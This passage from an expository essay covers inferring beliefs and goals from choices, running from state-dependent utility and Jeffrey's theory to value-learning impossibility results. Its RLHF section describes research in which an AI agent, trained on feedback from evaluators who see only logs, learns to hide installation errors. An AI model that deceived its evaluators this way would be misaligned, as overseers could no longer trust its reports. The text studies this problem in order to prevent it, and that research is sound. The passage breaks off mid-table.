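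$$q(s)=\frac{k(s)\,p(s)}{K},\qquad v_s(x)=\frac{K\,u_s(x)}{k(s)}+c(s),\qquad\text{where } K=\sum_s k(s)\,p(s).$$

Dividing by $K$ makes the new probabilities add up to one. In each product $q(s)\,v_s(x_s)$ the factors cancel, so

$$\sum_s q(s)\,v_s(x_s)=\sum_s p(s)\,u_s(x_s)+\sum_s q(s)\,c(s).$$

The last term is the same for every act, so it cannot affect any choice, and even a softmax agent would choose each act as often as before. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, give this exchange with both the factor and the constant. Setting $k$ to 1/2 for rain and 1 for sun turns the first explanation of the woman's bets into the second. Because of the constants, her bets also cannot show whether she likes rain. If she hates it, every outcome in the rain is worth less to her by the same amount, and her choice of ticket does not affect the weather, so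 her bets would be the same.

The factors can be any positive numbers, so any probability strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with her bets. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) stresses that this holds even when a utility that is the same in every state would explain the choices. Such a utility would explain her bets, but that simpler explanation could still be false.

Betting odds can be a poor guide to belief. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) gives the example of a woman who thinks her husband has a 10% chance of recovering. Suppose a dollar is worth three times as much to her if he recovers. She will value a dollar paid if he recovers at $0.1\times3=0.3$ and a dollar paid if he doesn't at 0.9, the same ratio as for someone who doesn't care about him and thinks he has a 25% chance.

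Whether an observer needs to tell beliefs and goals apart depends on what the observer wants to do. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* considers a government that wants more people to wear seat belts. Drivers may leave their belts off because the belts are uncomfortable, or because they think only reckless drivers have accidents. A more comfortable belt would help in the first case and an information campaign in the second, but the drivers' present behaviour may be the same in both.

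### Why new information may not help

The woman's reaction to evidence does not show what she believed beforehand. Suppose her barometer falls, and she thinks a fall is twice as likely before rain as before sun. Under the first explanation, her odds on rain go from 2 to 1 to 4 to 1, so she will now swap a dollar in the rain for $4 in the sun. Under the second, her odds go from even to 2 to 1, but a dollar is still worth twice as much to her in the rain, so she will make the same swap. Karni and Schmeidler point out that different starting probabilities lead to different updated ones under Bayes' rule, yet the choices still agree.

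A different kind of message could separate the explanations. Suppose a forecaster the woman trusts completely puts the chance of rain at 50%. If she had thought it was 2/3, she will now exchange rain dollars for sun dollars one for one. If she already thought it was 50%, she will still ask for two sun dollars for each rain dollar. To use this test, the observer has to know that she takes the forecast at face value. In the barometer case the evidence meant the same thing under both explanations, but here the forecast is evidence against rain only if she had thought rain was more likely than 50%.

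### Prizes of constant value

Savage's assumption that some prizes are worth the same in every state rules out this exchange. If one such prize is better than another, an agent who would rather get the better one if it rains and the worse one if it is sunny than the reverse must think rain more likely. An observer can then estimate her probability for rain by comparing rain with events whose probabilities are already clear, such as runs of coin tosses. If she prefers a bet on rain to a 66% chance of the better prize, but prefers a 67% chance to the bet, her probability for rain is between 66% and 67%.

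Savage's axiom P4 requires that the choice of which event to bet on not depend on the size of the prize. Karni and Schmeidler use the example of a man considering life insurance to show how this can fail. Money is worth its amount to him if he lives and the square root of its amount if he dies. He can bet on an event that has a 5% chance and can happen only if he lives, or on one that has a one-in-three chance and can happen only if he dies. For a $100 prize he prefers the first bet, since $0.05\times100=5$ and $\tfrac13\times10\approx3.3$. For a $25 prize he prefers the second, since $0.05\times25=1.25$ and $\tfrac13\times5\approx1.7$. An observer can tell from this reversal that the value of money to the man depends on whether he lives.

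The woman with the tickets would pass the same test. Doubling the value of money in the rain doubles the value of every prize there, so she prefers to bet on the same event whatever the prize. P4 therefore detects utilities whose shape differs between states, but not those that differ only in scale. Savage's theorem picks out the one probability that goes with a state-independent utility, whether or not the agent has such a utility.

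Prizes that are the same in every state can also be hard to find. In *Context-Dependent Utilities*, Gaifman and Liu (2015) discuss Savage's example of a man who has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide whether to add a sixth that may be rotten. One possible result is a six-egg omelette. To derive utilities, Savage tacitly assumes that every result has a *constant act*, which produces that result in every state. Some act must therefore produce a good six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. In another of his examples, a woman must buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet before she knows where a picnic will be. Owning a bathing suit is worth more near water, so Savage counted "a refreshing swim with friends" as the prize instead. A constant act would then have to give her that swim even if the picnic site had nowhere to swim.

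Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts, which give the same result in every state, are enough for any problem with finitely many acts, events and results. This removes the need for impossible acts, such as one that produces a good omelette even when an egg is rotten, but each of the two remaining prizes must still have the same value in every state.

### Two currencies

Money seems the natural candidate for a constant prize, but we have to choose which currency to use. *State-dependent utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane 2016, a reprint of a 1990 article) describes an agent who receives amounts of two currencies when the exchange rate is uncertain, where each possible rate is a state of the world.

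Suppose that tomorrow a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen, and that a trader is indifferent between receiving $1 only if the rate is 100 and receiving $1 only if it is 200. An observer who treats a dollar as constant in value concludes that she thinks the two rates equally likely. But she can change the dollar into yen, so she is also indifferent between receiving 100 yen at the first rate and 200 yen at the second. An observer who treats a yen as constant in value concludes that she thinks the first rate twice as likely as the second, with a probability of 2/3.

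Suppose that twice as much of either currency is worth twice as much to her. Both observers can then explain all her choices with a utility that is the same in every state, and each can apply Savage's theorem to get a unique probability. Their probabilities differ because a dollar and a yen cannot both keep a constant value while the rate between them changes. A third observer who measured value in a bundle of one dollar and 100 yen, worth $2 at the first rate and $1.50 at the second, would find a probability of $2/(2+1.5)$, or 57%.

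The trader might have a real view about which currency keeps its value. If she lives in Tokyo and will spend everything there, the yen seems the better choice, although even that assumes prices in Tokyo don't change with the exchange rate. But this reasoning relies on facts about her life that her bets don't reveal, since they would look the same if she lived in Chicago. Savage had noticed a similar phenomenon and attributed it to constructing a "small world", a simplified set of states for a particular decision. Schervish and colleagues show that this too involves two equivalent descriptions that treat different acts as constant.

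Karni and Schmeidler suggest that economists who need a definite probability fix the value of a small additional gain, starting from the agent's present wealth, at 1 in every state. By this convention, the probability of rain is 2/3 for the woman with the tickets, whichever explanation is true. The number is useful because a person who dislikes risk will put at least a little money into a risky asset exactly when its expected return, calculated with these probabilities, is higher than a safe asset's. But Karni and Schmeidler warn that this probability need not represent what the agent believes. It can also change when she becomes richer, even if she has learned nothing about the weather.

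### Looking beyond the agent's bets

One way to recover the belief itself, which goes back to Karni, Schmeidler and Vind in 1983, is to ask about hypothetical choices in which the probabilities of the states are given. An observer could ask the woman to imagine that a fair coin will decide the weather, and then ask whether she would rather have $1 if it brings rain or $2 if it brings sun. If she is still indifferent, a dollar must be worth twice as much to her in the rain, so her probability for real rain was 1/2. If she now prefers the $2, a dollar may be worth the same to her in both states, and the observer can find the exact ratio of its values by varying the amounts. Schervish and colleagues prove a theorem of this type in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state, and no prize needs to have the same value in every state.

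A coin toss cannot decide the weather or whether a husband recovers, so the woman's answers are reports of what she would do if it could. The observer has to trust that she can imagine that situation and would value money in it as she does in real life.

Lu (2019) instead used random choice, meaning how often an agent makes each choice. These frequencies can help when single reactions to evidence do not. Suppose the woman consults a private source of information each morning. Beforehand, a rain dollar is always worth 2 sun dollars to her. Afterwards, it is worth 8 sun dollars on half of the mornings and 0.5 on the other half. If money has the same value to her in both states, her probability of rain starts at 67% and moves to 89% or 33%, which average 61%. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her in the rain, her probability starts at 50% and moves to 80% or 20%, which average 50%.

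A Bayesian cannot expect her probability to go up or down on average, because if she did, she would have reason to change it immediately. So the first explanation fails, and the only ratio between the two values of money that passes this test is 2. The test assumes she is right about how often her source will bring each kind of news. If she wrongly expected good news most mornings, the observer would infer the wrong ratio.

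### Agents who do not maximise expected utility

In all of these arguments, the agent has a single probability for each state. Mononen proves that an observer can often recover both beliefs and state-dependent utilities if the agent instead considers a range of probabilities. This is because the number $K$ in the exchange depends on $p$. With one probability, $K$ rescales every value equally, so choices don't change, but with a range of probabilities, each has a different $K$, so the exchange changes how the values calculated from them compare.

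Suppose a cautious man thinks his chance of injury is between 20% and 60%, and judges each insurance contract by its value at the worst probability in that range. A dollar is worth 2 to him if he is injured and 1 if he is healthy. When a contract would leave him with less utility if injured than if healthy, he uses 60%, and will give up $(0.6\times2)/0.4=3$ dollars if healthy for one more dollar if injured. When it would leave him with less utility if healthy, he uses 20%, and will give up only $(0.2\times2)/0.8=0.5$ dollars.

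His rate of exchange therefore jumps where his utility is the same in both states, which happens when he would have twice as many dollars if healthy as if injured. An observer who sees where the jump occurs learns that a dollar is worth twice as much to him when he is injured. The observer can then divide the rates of 3 and 0.5 by 2 to get odds of 1.5 and 0.25, which correspond to the 60% and the 20%.

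Schervish, Kadane and Seidenfeld give an example in which a similar kind of caution reveals the currency in which a person counts losses. She must choose between one option that loses 0.5 units of a currency in one state and 2 in the other, and a second option that loses 1 unit in either state. She chooses the second because its largest possible loss is smaller. Suppose she instead uses another currency, whose unit is worth 0.5 units of the first currency in the first state and 2 in the second. The first option then loses 1 unit in either state and the second loses 2 or 0.5, so she chooses the first. For someone who minimises expected loss, a change in the probabilities can make up for the change of currency. She would choose the second option if she used the first currency and thought the states equally likely, or if she used the other currency and gave the states probabilities of 20% and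 80%. The cautious person uses no probabilities, so an observer who knows her rule can tell from her choice which currency she is using.

Mononen calls the failure of identification a "knife-edge case" because it depends on expected utility being linear in the probabilities. That is mathematically fair, but most methods for inferring goals assume expected utility, so the failure is the usual case in practice. Identification also requires the agent to be unsure about the relative likelihood of every pair of states. Under a broader family of cautious rules, which allow every probability but count some as less plausible than others, the observer can still recover the probabilities, but the constant $c(s)$ in each state is again undetermined.

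### Jeffrey's theory

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) avoids constant prizes. The agent ranks propositions by how welcome each would be as news, and the theory makes no sharp distinction between acts, states and prizes. The desirability $D$ of a proposition is the average desirability of the different ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. For example, the desirability of "it will be windy" is a weighted average of the desirabilities of windy rain and windy sun.

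Probability is not unique here either. Set the scale so that a proposition that is certain, and so brings no news, has a desirability of 0. Then for any number $c$ that keeps $1+cD(A)$ positive for every proposition $A$, the definitions

$$P'(A)=P(A)\,\big(1+cD(A)\big),\qquad D'(A)=\frac{D(A)}{1+cD(A)}$$

give the same ranking. The product $P'(A)\,D'(A)$ equals $P(A)\,D(A)$, so averages still come out correctly, and $D'$ rises whenever $D$ does. With $c=0.5$, for instance:

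| | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.67 |
| Sun | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 |

One agent thinks rain and sun are equally likely and likes rain as much as she dislikes sun. The other thinks rain is three times as likely as sun, but likes rain less and dislikes sun more than the first agent does. They rank all propositions about the weather in the same way, so the ranking does not even show whether an agent thinks rain is more likely than sun. The freedom to exchange beliefs for goals is narrower here than in the weather bets, because only one number, $c$, can vary instead of a factor for every state. This freedom disappears if there is no limit either to how good or to how bad the news could be, because any $c$ other than zero would then make some probability negative.

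### Poker and tennis

Outside the laboratory, an observer usually sees far fewer choices than these theories assume, so even opposite goals can be hard to tell apart. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and has four tens, which only a straight flush can beat. Bob has raised with great confidence, and she must either call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, or fold. She may think he is very unlikely to have a straight flush, or she may take his confidence seriously. She may want his money, or she may hope to take him home after the game and think he will be more receptive if he wins.

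| What Alice wants | She thinks her hand is better | She thinks Bob's hand is better |
|---|---|---|
| To win money | calls | folds |
| To lose money to Bob | folds | calls |

Suppose calling gains Alice $10 compared with folding if her hand is better, and costs her $10 if it is worse. If she wants money and thinks she has a 90% chance of holding the better hand, calling is worth $0.9\times10-0.1\times10=8$ to her. If she wants to lose money and thinks she has a 10% chance, she expects calling to lose $8 on average, which is also worth 8 to her. The two Alices would call equally often even if they used softmax choice.

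The factors in the weather example could not have produced this exchange, because they are positive and so never turn a good prize into a bad one. Here the goal is reversed, and the belief is reversed to match. This works because calling is the only bet on Bob's hand that Alice can make. If she thought Bob had the straight flush, she would accept a stranger's secret offer of an even bet that he had it, because taking the stranger's money would not affect Bob's mood.

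Her earlier play might not help, since she could have played to win so that Bob's final victory would be more satisfying. Asking her might not help either, because people have reasons to lie about both their poker strategy and whom they are attracted to. Giving her more options, such as raising, would rule out some combinations of goal and belief but add others that involve different beliefs about how Bob would respond to a raise.

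The tennis study in Rawat and Rust's survey inferred unknown beliefs from a known goal. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, whatever else happens, then no factor can be moved between beliefs and goals. Suppose a server who uses softmax choice, with a temperature of 0.05 on this scale, aims wide on 60% of serves and down the middle on 40%. The formula for differences in value gives $0.05\times\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.02$, so she must think that serving wide raises her chance of winning by two percentage points. If both serves actually win equally often, she is overrating the wide one.

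The calculation gives only the difference between her two estimates. The result also depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the same serves would imply a difference of four points. A scoring rule does not always reveal an agent's goal, since Alice's game had a scoring rule and her goal was still unclear. An observer who can set the agent's goal does not need to guess it.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

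The same exchange can arise when people train AI systems on human judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, evaluators compare pairs of results, and an algorithm infers a reward from their preferences and trains the system to maximise it. An evaluator who approves of a log file with no error messages may not mind hidden errors, or may believe that there were none. The standard method assumes that she saw everything, so it treats her as approving of what actually happened, including any hidden errors.

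Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out how much her preferences reveal if the researcher knows her beliefs. Let $G(\vec s)$ be the total reward of a sequence of states $\vec s$. The evaluator sees only an observation $o$, and $B(\vec s\mid o)$ is the probability she then gives to each sequence. Her estimate of the total is

$$(BG)(o)=\sum_{\vec s}B(\vec s\mid o)\,G(\vec s),$$

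and she prefers one observation to another by the softmax rule applied to these estimates. The theorem is that another function $\tilde G$ produces exactly the same preferences if and only if

$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ satisfies two conditions. First, $(BG')(o)=0$ for every observation, so that wherever $G'$ raises the value of something the evaluator thinks may have happened, it lowers the value of something else to compensate. Second, $G'$ must itself be the total of some reward on states. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such $G'$ the *ambiguity*.

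The proof relies on the fact that softmax preferences fix the differences between her estimates. The estimates from two functions that fit can therefore differ only by a constant. Subtracting that constant leaves a difference between the functions whose estimate is zero for every observation.

In the main example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. If it tries, it can run the installation normally or add an instruction that hides error messages. The evaluator sees only the log. Installing the drivers is worth 1, successfully installing CUDA adds 10, a visible failure subtracts 5 and a hidden one subtracts 6. When two sequences of events produce the same log, we assume the evaluator gives each a probability of one half. The last column shows different totals that would lead to the same feedback.

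| After installing the drivers, the agent | The log shows | True total | Evaluator's estimate | Other totals that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | drivers only | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| hides errors and fails | drivers only | −5 | −2 | −5 |
| runs normally and fails | drivers and an error | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| runs normally and succeeds | drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| hides errors and succeeds | drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 | 15 |

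Suppose the second installation succeeds half the time. Running it normally is then worth $(11-4)/2=3.5$ and hiding errors is worth $(11-5)/2=3$, so the agent should run it normally. The standard method treats the evaluator's estimates as the true totals. It values running normally at 3.5 but hiding errors at $(11-2)/2=4.5$, so it trains the agent to hide errors.

A method that takes her beliefs into account can correct for this, but it may still go wrong because both kinds of success produce the same log, and her feedback shows only that they average 11. If the method assigns them 7 and 15, hiding errors seems to be worth $(15-5)/2=5$ and running normally $(7-4)/2=1.5$. Lang and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated evaluator in four settings. The standard method never found the best policy. The method that modelled her beliefs found it in three settings, but still learned to hide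 errors in the one just described. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the theory predicts ambiguity there too.

Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy seems best, but it does not always arise when an evaluator's view is incomplete. In a second example, the agent installs Python and may then try to install NumPy, which produces no log message if the installation succeeds. A log that shows only Python may therefore mean that the agent stopped or that it installed NumPy successfully. The evaluator's judgements of the other logs determine the value of stopping. If stopping is worth 1, her estimate for the unclear log is 3.5, and she gives a quiet success a 50% chance, then a quiet success must be worth $(3.5-0.5\times1)/0.5=6$. Lang and colleagues also prove that without this ambiguity, a small enough error in the researcher's account of the evaluator's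 beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred totals.

### Modelling what evaluators believe

In realistic tasks, no evaluator has a probability for every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security flaw. The evaluator attaches a value to each feature, and her feedback is the sum of these values, each weighted by how strongly she believes the feature is present. The true value is the same sum calculated from the actual features instead of her beliefs about them.

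Suppose an evaluator gives a valid piece of code a score of 3 without noticing that it has a security flaw. If she never notices a flaw in anything she evaluates, her feedback contains no information about how she values flaws, and a reward that favours them fits as well as one that penalises them. Now suppose she notices a flaw in a second valid piece of code and scores it at −7. A flaw must be worth −10 to her, so the first piece was really worth −7 as well. A researcher who knows that she missed the first flaw can work this out, even though the evaluator is still wrong about that piece.

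Lang and Forré prove that, in general, the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible result can be written as a weighted sum of the features she believed she saw. Fewer examples may be enough if the researcher already knows something about her values, for instance that she values two features in exactly opposite ways.

The method needs an account of the evaluator's beliefs that does not already contain her values. Lang and Forré point out that a model with a single feature, "goodness", can represent any values and any feedback. But a researcher using that model would have to specify how much goodness each result contains, which requires already knowing the evaluator's values. The method is therefore useful only if it is easier to find out what evaluators believe than what they want. This seems plausible when evaluators miss security flaws, because an expert can look for those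 flaws afterwards.

The researcher can replace the evaluator's exact model with a broader one if the broader model can represent every combination of values and feedback that the evaluator's model can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. The second condition is harder to meet, because a broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers. Lang and Forré suggest building a broader model from the internal representations of large AI models, which may contain the concepts that people use. They present this proposal as preliminary and have not tested it.

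## When the agent's way of deciding is unknown

A woman who lights a cigarette after dinner every evening may enjoy smoking, or she may want to stop and be unable to. Her beliefs about cigarettes can be the same in both cases, but her planner, the rule that turns what she wants into what she does, is different. An observer who has to infer both the planner and the goal faces more ambiguity than one who only has to infer the goal.

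### Pairs of planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied an observer who knows nothing about an agent's planner. They treat the planner as a function $p$ that takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy $p(R)$. It includes everything that determines how the agent acts on its reward, such as false beliefs, forgetfulness and limited foresight. A pair $(p,R)$ is *compatible* with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. The observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so any difficulty in inferring the reward does not come from a lack of data.

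For an agent that always picks A over B, three compatible pairs are easy to find:

| Explanation | Reward (A, B) | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| It wants to do exactly what it does | 1, 0 | takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| It wants the opposite and always fails | −1, 0 | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| It wants nothing | 0, 0 | takes A by reflex, whatever the reward |

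An observer can construct these *degenerate* pairs for any policy. The top row uses a policy-matching reward, which is 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for any other action.

Suppose A is lighting the cigarette. If the woman wants to do exactly what she does, a machine built to help her would keep her supplied with cigarettes. If she wants the opposite, it would hide them, and if she wants nothing, it would have no reason to act. Her friends might say that she wants to stop but is addicted. A higher reward for B and a planner that gives in to cravings would also fit her behaviour.

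### The no-free-lunch theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always returns the policy. Observing the policy therefore rules out no rewards, and it rules out only planners that could not produce the policy from any reward. With ten states and four actions, a known softmax planner left ten free numbers in the reward, whereas an unknown planner leaves all 40 free.

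Results of this kind, in which no method succeeds without assumptions about the problem, are known as *no-free-lunch* theorems. A Bayesian observer runs into the same difficulty when trying to calculate how likely the policy is under a given reward:

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_p P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p).$$

The calculation depends on $P(p)$, the probability of each planner before any behaviour is observed, and this cannot be derived from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

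We can measure the harm from this ignorance by *regret*, the difference between the reward a policy earns and the most that any policy could earn. Suppose a machine has to act for the woman without knowing her reward. Whatever policy it follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), for a robot whose reward signal may be wrong.

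To see why, take the reward $R$ for which the best and worst policies are furthest apart, and let $M$ and $m$ be the total rewards they earn. If the true reward is $R$ and the machine's policy earns $x$, its regret is $M-x$. But the true reward might be $-R$. The best possible total is then $-m$, the machine's policy earns $-x$, and its regret is $x-m$. The two regrets add up to $M-m$, so at least one is at least $(M-m)/2$.

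*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates the bound with an agent that can move between two states, only one of which gives reward. If the agent does not know which one, no strategy has a better worst case than alternating between them, which loses half of the attainable value either way.

The bound concerns the worst case, so it applies only to an observer who cannot exclude either $R$ or $-R$. If the observer had reason to think that a particular state was the rewarding one with 90% probability, it could stay there and lose only 10% of the attainable value on average. But the theorem shows that the observer cannot get that probability from the policy of an agent whose planner is unknown.

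### Why more environments do not help

Swapping the contents of the robot's two rooms can reveal a habit of turning left. But an observer who assumes nothing about how the robot decides must also consider a habit of going wherever the sofa is, and no swap can distinguish that habit from a preference for the sofa.

The opposite goal is even harder to exclude. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that does with each reward what $p$ would do with its negative, so that $-p(R)=p(-R)$. Then

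$$-p(-R)=p\big(-(-R)\big)=p(R).$$

The pair $(-p,-R)$ therefore gives the same policy as $(p,R)$ in every environment. An observer cannot exclude it even by assuming that the agent's planner and reward stay the same across environments. Amin and Singh could recover a reward from their experiments, up to an additive constant and a scale factor, because they assumed that the agent was a maximiser. An agent that perfectly minimised the negative of that reward would have behaved identically in every experiment.

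### Preferring simple explanations

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. To apply this idea here, we need a measure of simplicity. The *description length* of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has a short description, because a program can print "0" in a loop. A list of the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the list itself.

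Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate pairs are about as short as any compatible pair can be. Suppose the shortest planner-reward pair that fits a person's behaviour takes a million bits. A program for the person's policy can be that pair plus an instruction to run the planner on the reward, which might take 100 bits. The pair in which the person wants nothing can be the policy program plus an instruction to ignore the reward and set it to zero, which might take another 100, for a total of at most 1,000,200 bits. The pair in which the person wants exactly what they do needs a different short addition to the policy program, which gives a reward of 1 for matching the policy and picks the action with the highest reward.

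These numbers are invented, but the proof requires only that the extra instructions be short. Negating both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction, so every planner-reward pair has about the same description length as its opposite. If the right account of a person is that she seeks pleasure fairly competently, the account in which she seeks misery and fails in exactly the corresponding ways is almost as simple.

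Counting running time as well as length still does not favour the intended explanation. A planner that ignores its reward takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Calculating a policy-matching reward for each possible action takes longer, but Armstrong and Mindermann show how to avoid the extra time if the planner can read the program that calculates the reward. Penalising complexity only in the reward would favour the agent that wants nothing, and penalising it only in the planner would favour the simple maximiser and minimiser.

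This shows only that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum. The intended pair, the one people would judge reasonable, might be close to it too. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is not, though they call this a conjecture. They point out that a reasonable account of human error needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and a person's own judgements can change after they hear an argument. Finally, nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, although people have been trying for a very long time.

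### Why no programming language is neutral

Description length depends on the programming language. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) gives the standard result, that for any two languages $L_1$ and $L_2$ there is a constant $C$ such that for every string $s$,

$$|K_{L_1}(s)-K_{L_2}(s)|<C.$$

Switching programming languages changes the length of the shortest program for a string by at most a constant, because a program in one language will run in the other with a translator in front of it. The constant is roughly the length of the translator and does not depend on the string. If one object takes a million bits to describe and another takes a thousand, a 5,000-bit translator cannot change which is simpler. But if two pairs of goals and ways of deciding differ by 200 bits, it can easily reverse their order.

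We can make the constant as large as we like by designing a language for the purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine one in which the symbol "0" stands for the intended pair and every other pair needs an extremely long program. The intended pair would then be the simplest, but only because the language's designer had already chosen it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which the instructions for turning one pair into another are short.

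In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to remove the dependence on language by weighting each computer by how often others emulate it in the long run. In his model, computers emulate each other at random, and the others should rarely end up emulating an unnatural one. He proved that no stable long-run frequencies exist for the set of all computers, and suggested that any other attempt to remove the dependence must fail too. Restricting the set can help, but someone still has to choose the restriction.

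Some languages are still more sensible choices than others. Ordinary programming languages all have a short way to write a minus sign, so a pair and its opposite have similar lengths in any of them. The comparison between the intended pair and the degenerate ones is more sensitive to the choice of language, because it may depend on differences in length that are small compared with the length of the translator.

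### Could the intended explanation still be the simplest?

Being "about as short" may not be enough for Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because a small difference in length can make a large difference in probability. Observers who prefer simplicity commonly give each explanation a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its description length in bits. An explanation that is 20 bits longer than another then starts out about a million times less likely. A referee for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper in 2018, made a related objection to the submitted version. If the constant in the result is large, the referee argued, an enormous number of pairs lie within that distance of the shortest, so it means little that the degenerate pairs are among them.

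A strict search for the shortest explanation would therefore find the intended pair first if that pair were the shortest of all. This would be the case if the shortest program for a person's behaviour contained her real goals and her real way of pursuing them. The degenerate pairs all contain a program for her behaviour, so they would contain the intended pair plus something extra. The complexity of human error doesn't rule this out, because any program that reproduces human behaviour will be complex.

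Armstrong and Mindermann's best argument against this possibility concerns information about mistakes. The intended pair determines how far the person falls short of her goals in every situation. The degenerate pairs contain almost no such information, because neither an agent that wants exactly what it does nor one that wants nothing can fall short of its goals. If no short program can compute a person's mistakes from her policy, then the intended pair must be longer than the policy by roughly the amount of the missing information. But if the shortest program for the policy already specifies the intended pair and computes the policy from it, the information about mistakes adds no length.

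The disagreement therefore depends on whether the simplest account of a human brain contains a separate goal and planner, divided where people would divide them. Such a division would be a remarkable coincidence in an organ that evolved piecemeal, although no theorem excludes it. Even then, the only thing counting against the opposite goal would be that its description is a couple of minus signs longer.

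Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and they too could choose a degenerate combination, such as an empty initial state and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Few people doubt that simplicity helps physicists, so someone could object that the same reasoning would prevent them from discovering laws of nature. One difference is that physicists can watch the same laws act on many different initial conditions, while an observer of one person sees one planner act on one reward and cannot swap in a different reward to see how the planner responds.

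A commenter on Armstrong's post *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* questioned whether a pair and its opposite are different. A chess program that picks the move with the highest score can be rewritten to reverse the sign of every score and pick the lowest. If the new version runs on a machine that stores positive numbers the way other machines store negative ones, the same wires carry the same signals as before. So whether the program is a maximiser or a minimiser seems to depend on how we describe the machine, not on the machine itself. Armstrong agreed that preferences are an interpretation of an agent, but in practice a machine meant to help the chess program still has to determine whether to help it win or lose.

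Another objection is that the theorem allows far too many planners. Most functions from rewards to policies don't describe how any brain could work, and a planner that ignores what the agent wants hardly counts as one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trace the pathological solutions partly to the planner's ability to behave arbitrarily in different environments. This is a good reason to study a narrower class of planners, and cognitive science may be able to supply one. The objection is compatible with the theorem, though, because evidence for the narrower class would have to come from something besides the behaviour the observer is trying to explain.

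### Assumptions that people already share

People judge each other's preferences every day, and often agree. The theorem implies that they cannot do this from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of these assumptions, together with enough data, would suffice to infer the rest.

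*Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* applies this to clickbait, which it roughly defines as something that people are likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. A company can train a program to recognise clickbait from examples, but the programmers who label the examples have to judge what users really want, which they can't infer from clicks. Armstrong thinks they can usually rely on their own judgement, because humans make very similar assumptions about each other. He expects the method to fail in unfamiliar cases and wherever the programmers' assumptions differ from the users'.

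It is unclear how small the set of assumptions can be. Ruling out the three degenerate pairs would leave many others that are nearly as bad. For example, an observer could divide all situations into two groups and say that the agent acts by reflex in one and wants exactly what it does in the other.

Looking inside the agent might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine two programs for Alice, the poker player who may want to win Bob's money or may be attracted to him and want to lose. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Both may call on the same hand, but someone who could read the programs would know which Alice wanted to win. That person would still be assuming that a variable called "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and the variables in a brain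 have no labels.

### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a computer could learn a person's biases without a researcher specifying them. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. People will recognise this as poor planning. A program that assumes she overvalues immediate rewards might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and might delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

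The experiment used simulated agents in 14-by-14 mazes with rewards on seven squares. There were twelve kinds of agent: one optimal, five with a bias such as seeing only nearby rewards or underestimating the risk of slipping, and a version of each of these six with softmax noise. A neural network served as the planner, so the computer could adjust both the planner and the rewards to fit the agents' behaviour.

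To get around the no-free-lunch theorem, Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar mazes. That assumption is not enough, because the agent might still be minimising the opposite reward, so they tried two further assumptions. In one case, the computer first learned the planner from 7,000 mazes whose rewards it knew. In the other, it knew no rewards, but started from a planner trained to be nearly optimal, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

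The table compares these methods with two fixed assumptions and with learning both parts from scratch. The score is the reward that a perfect planner would get by pursuing the inferred goal, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column shows how often the computer predicted the optimal agent's actions after the walls moved.

| Method | Score, average of all agents | Score, optimal agent | Actions predicted, optimal agent |
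|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal planner | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume softmax choice | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
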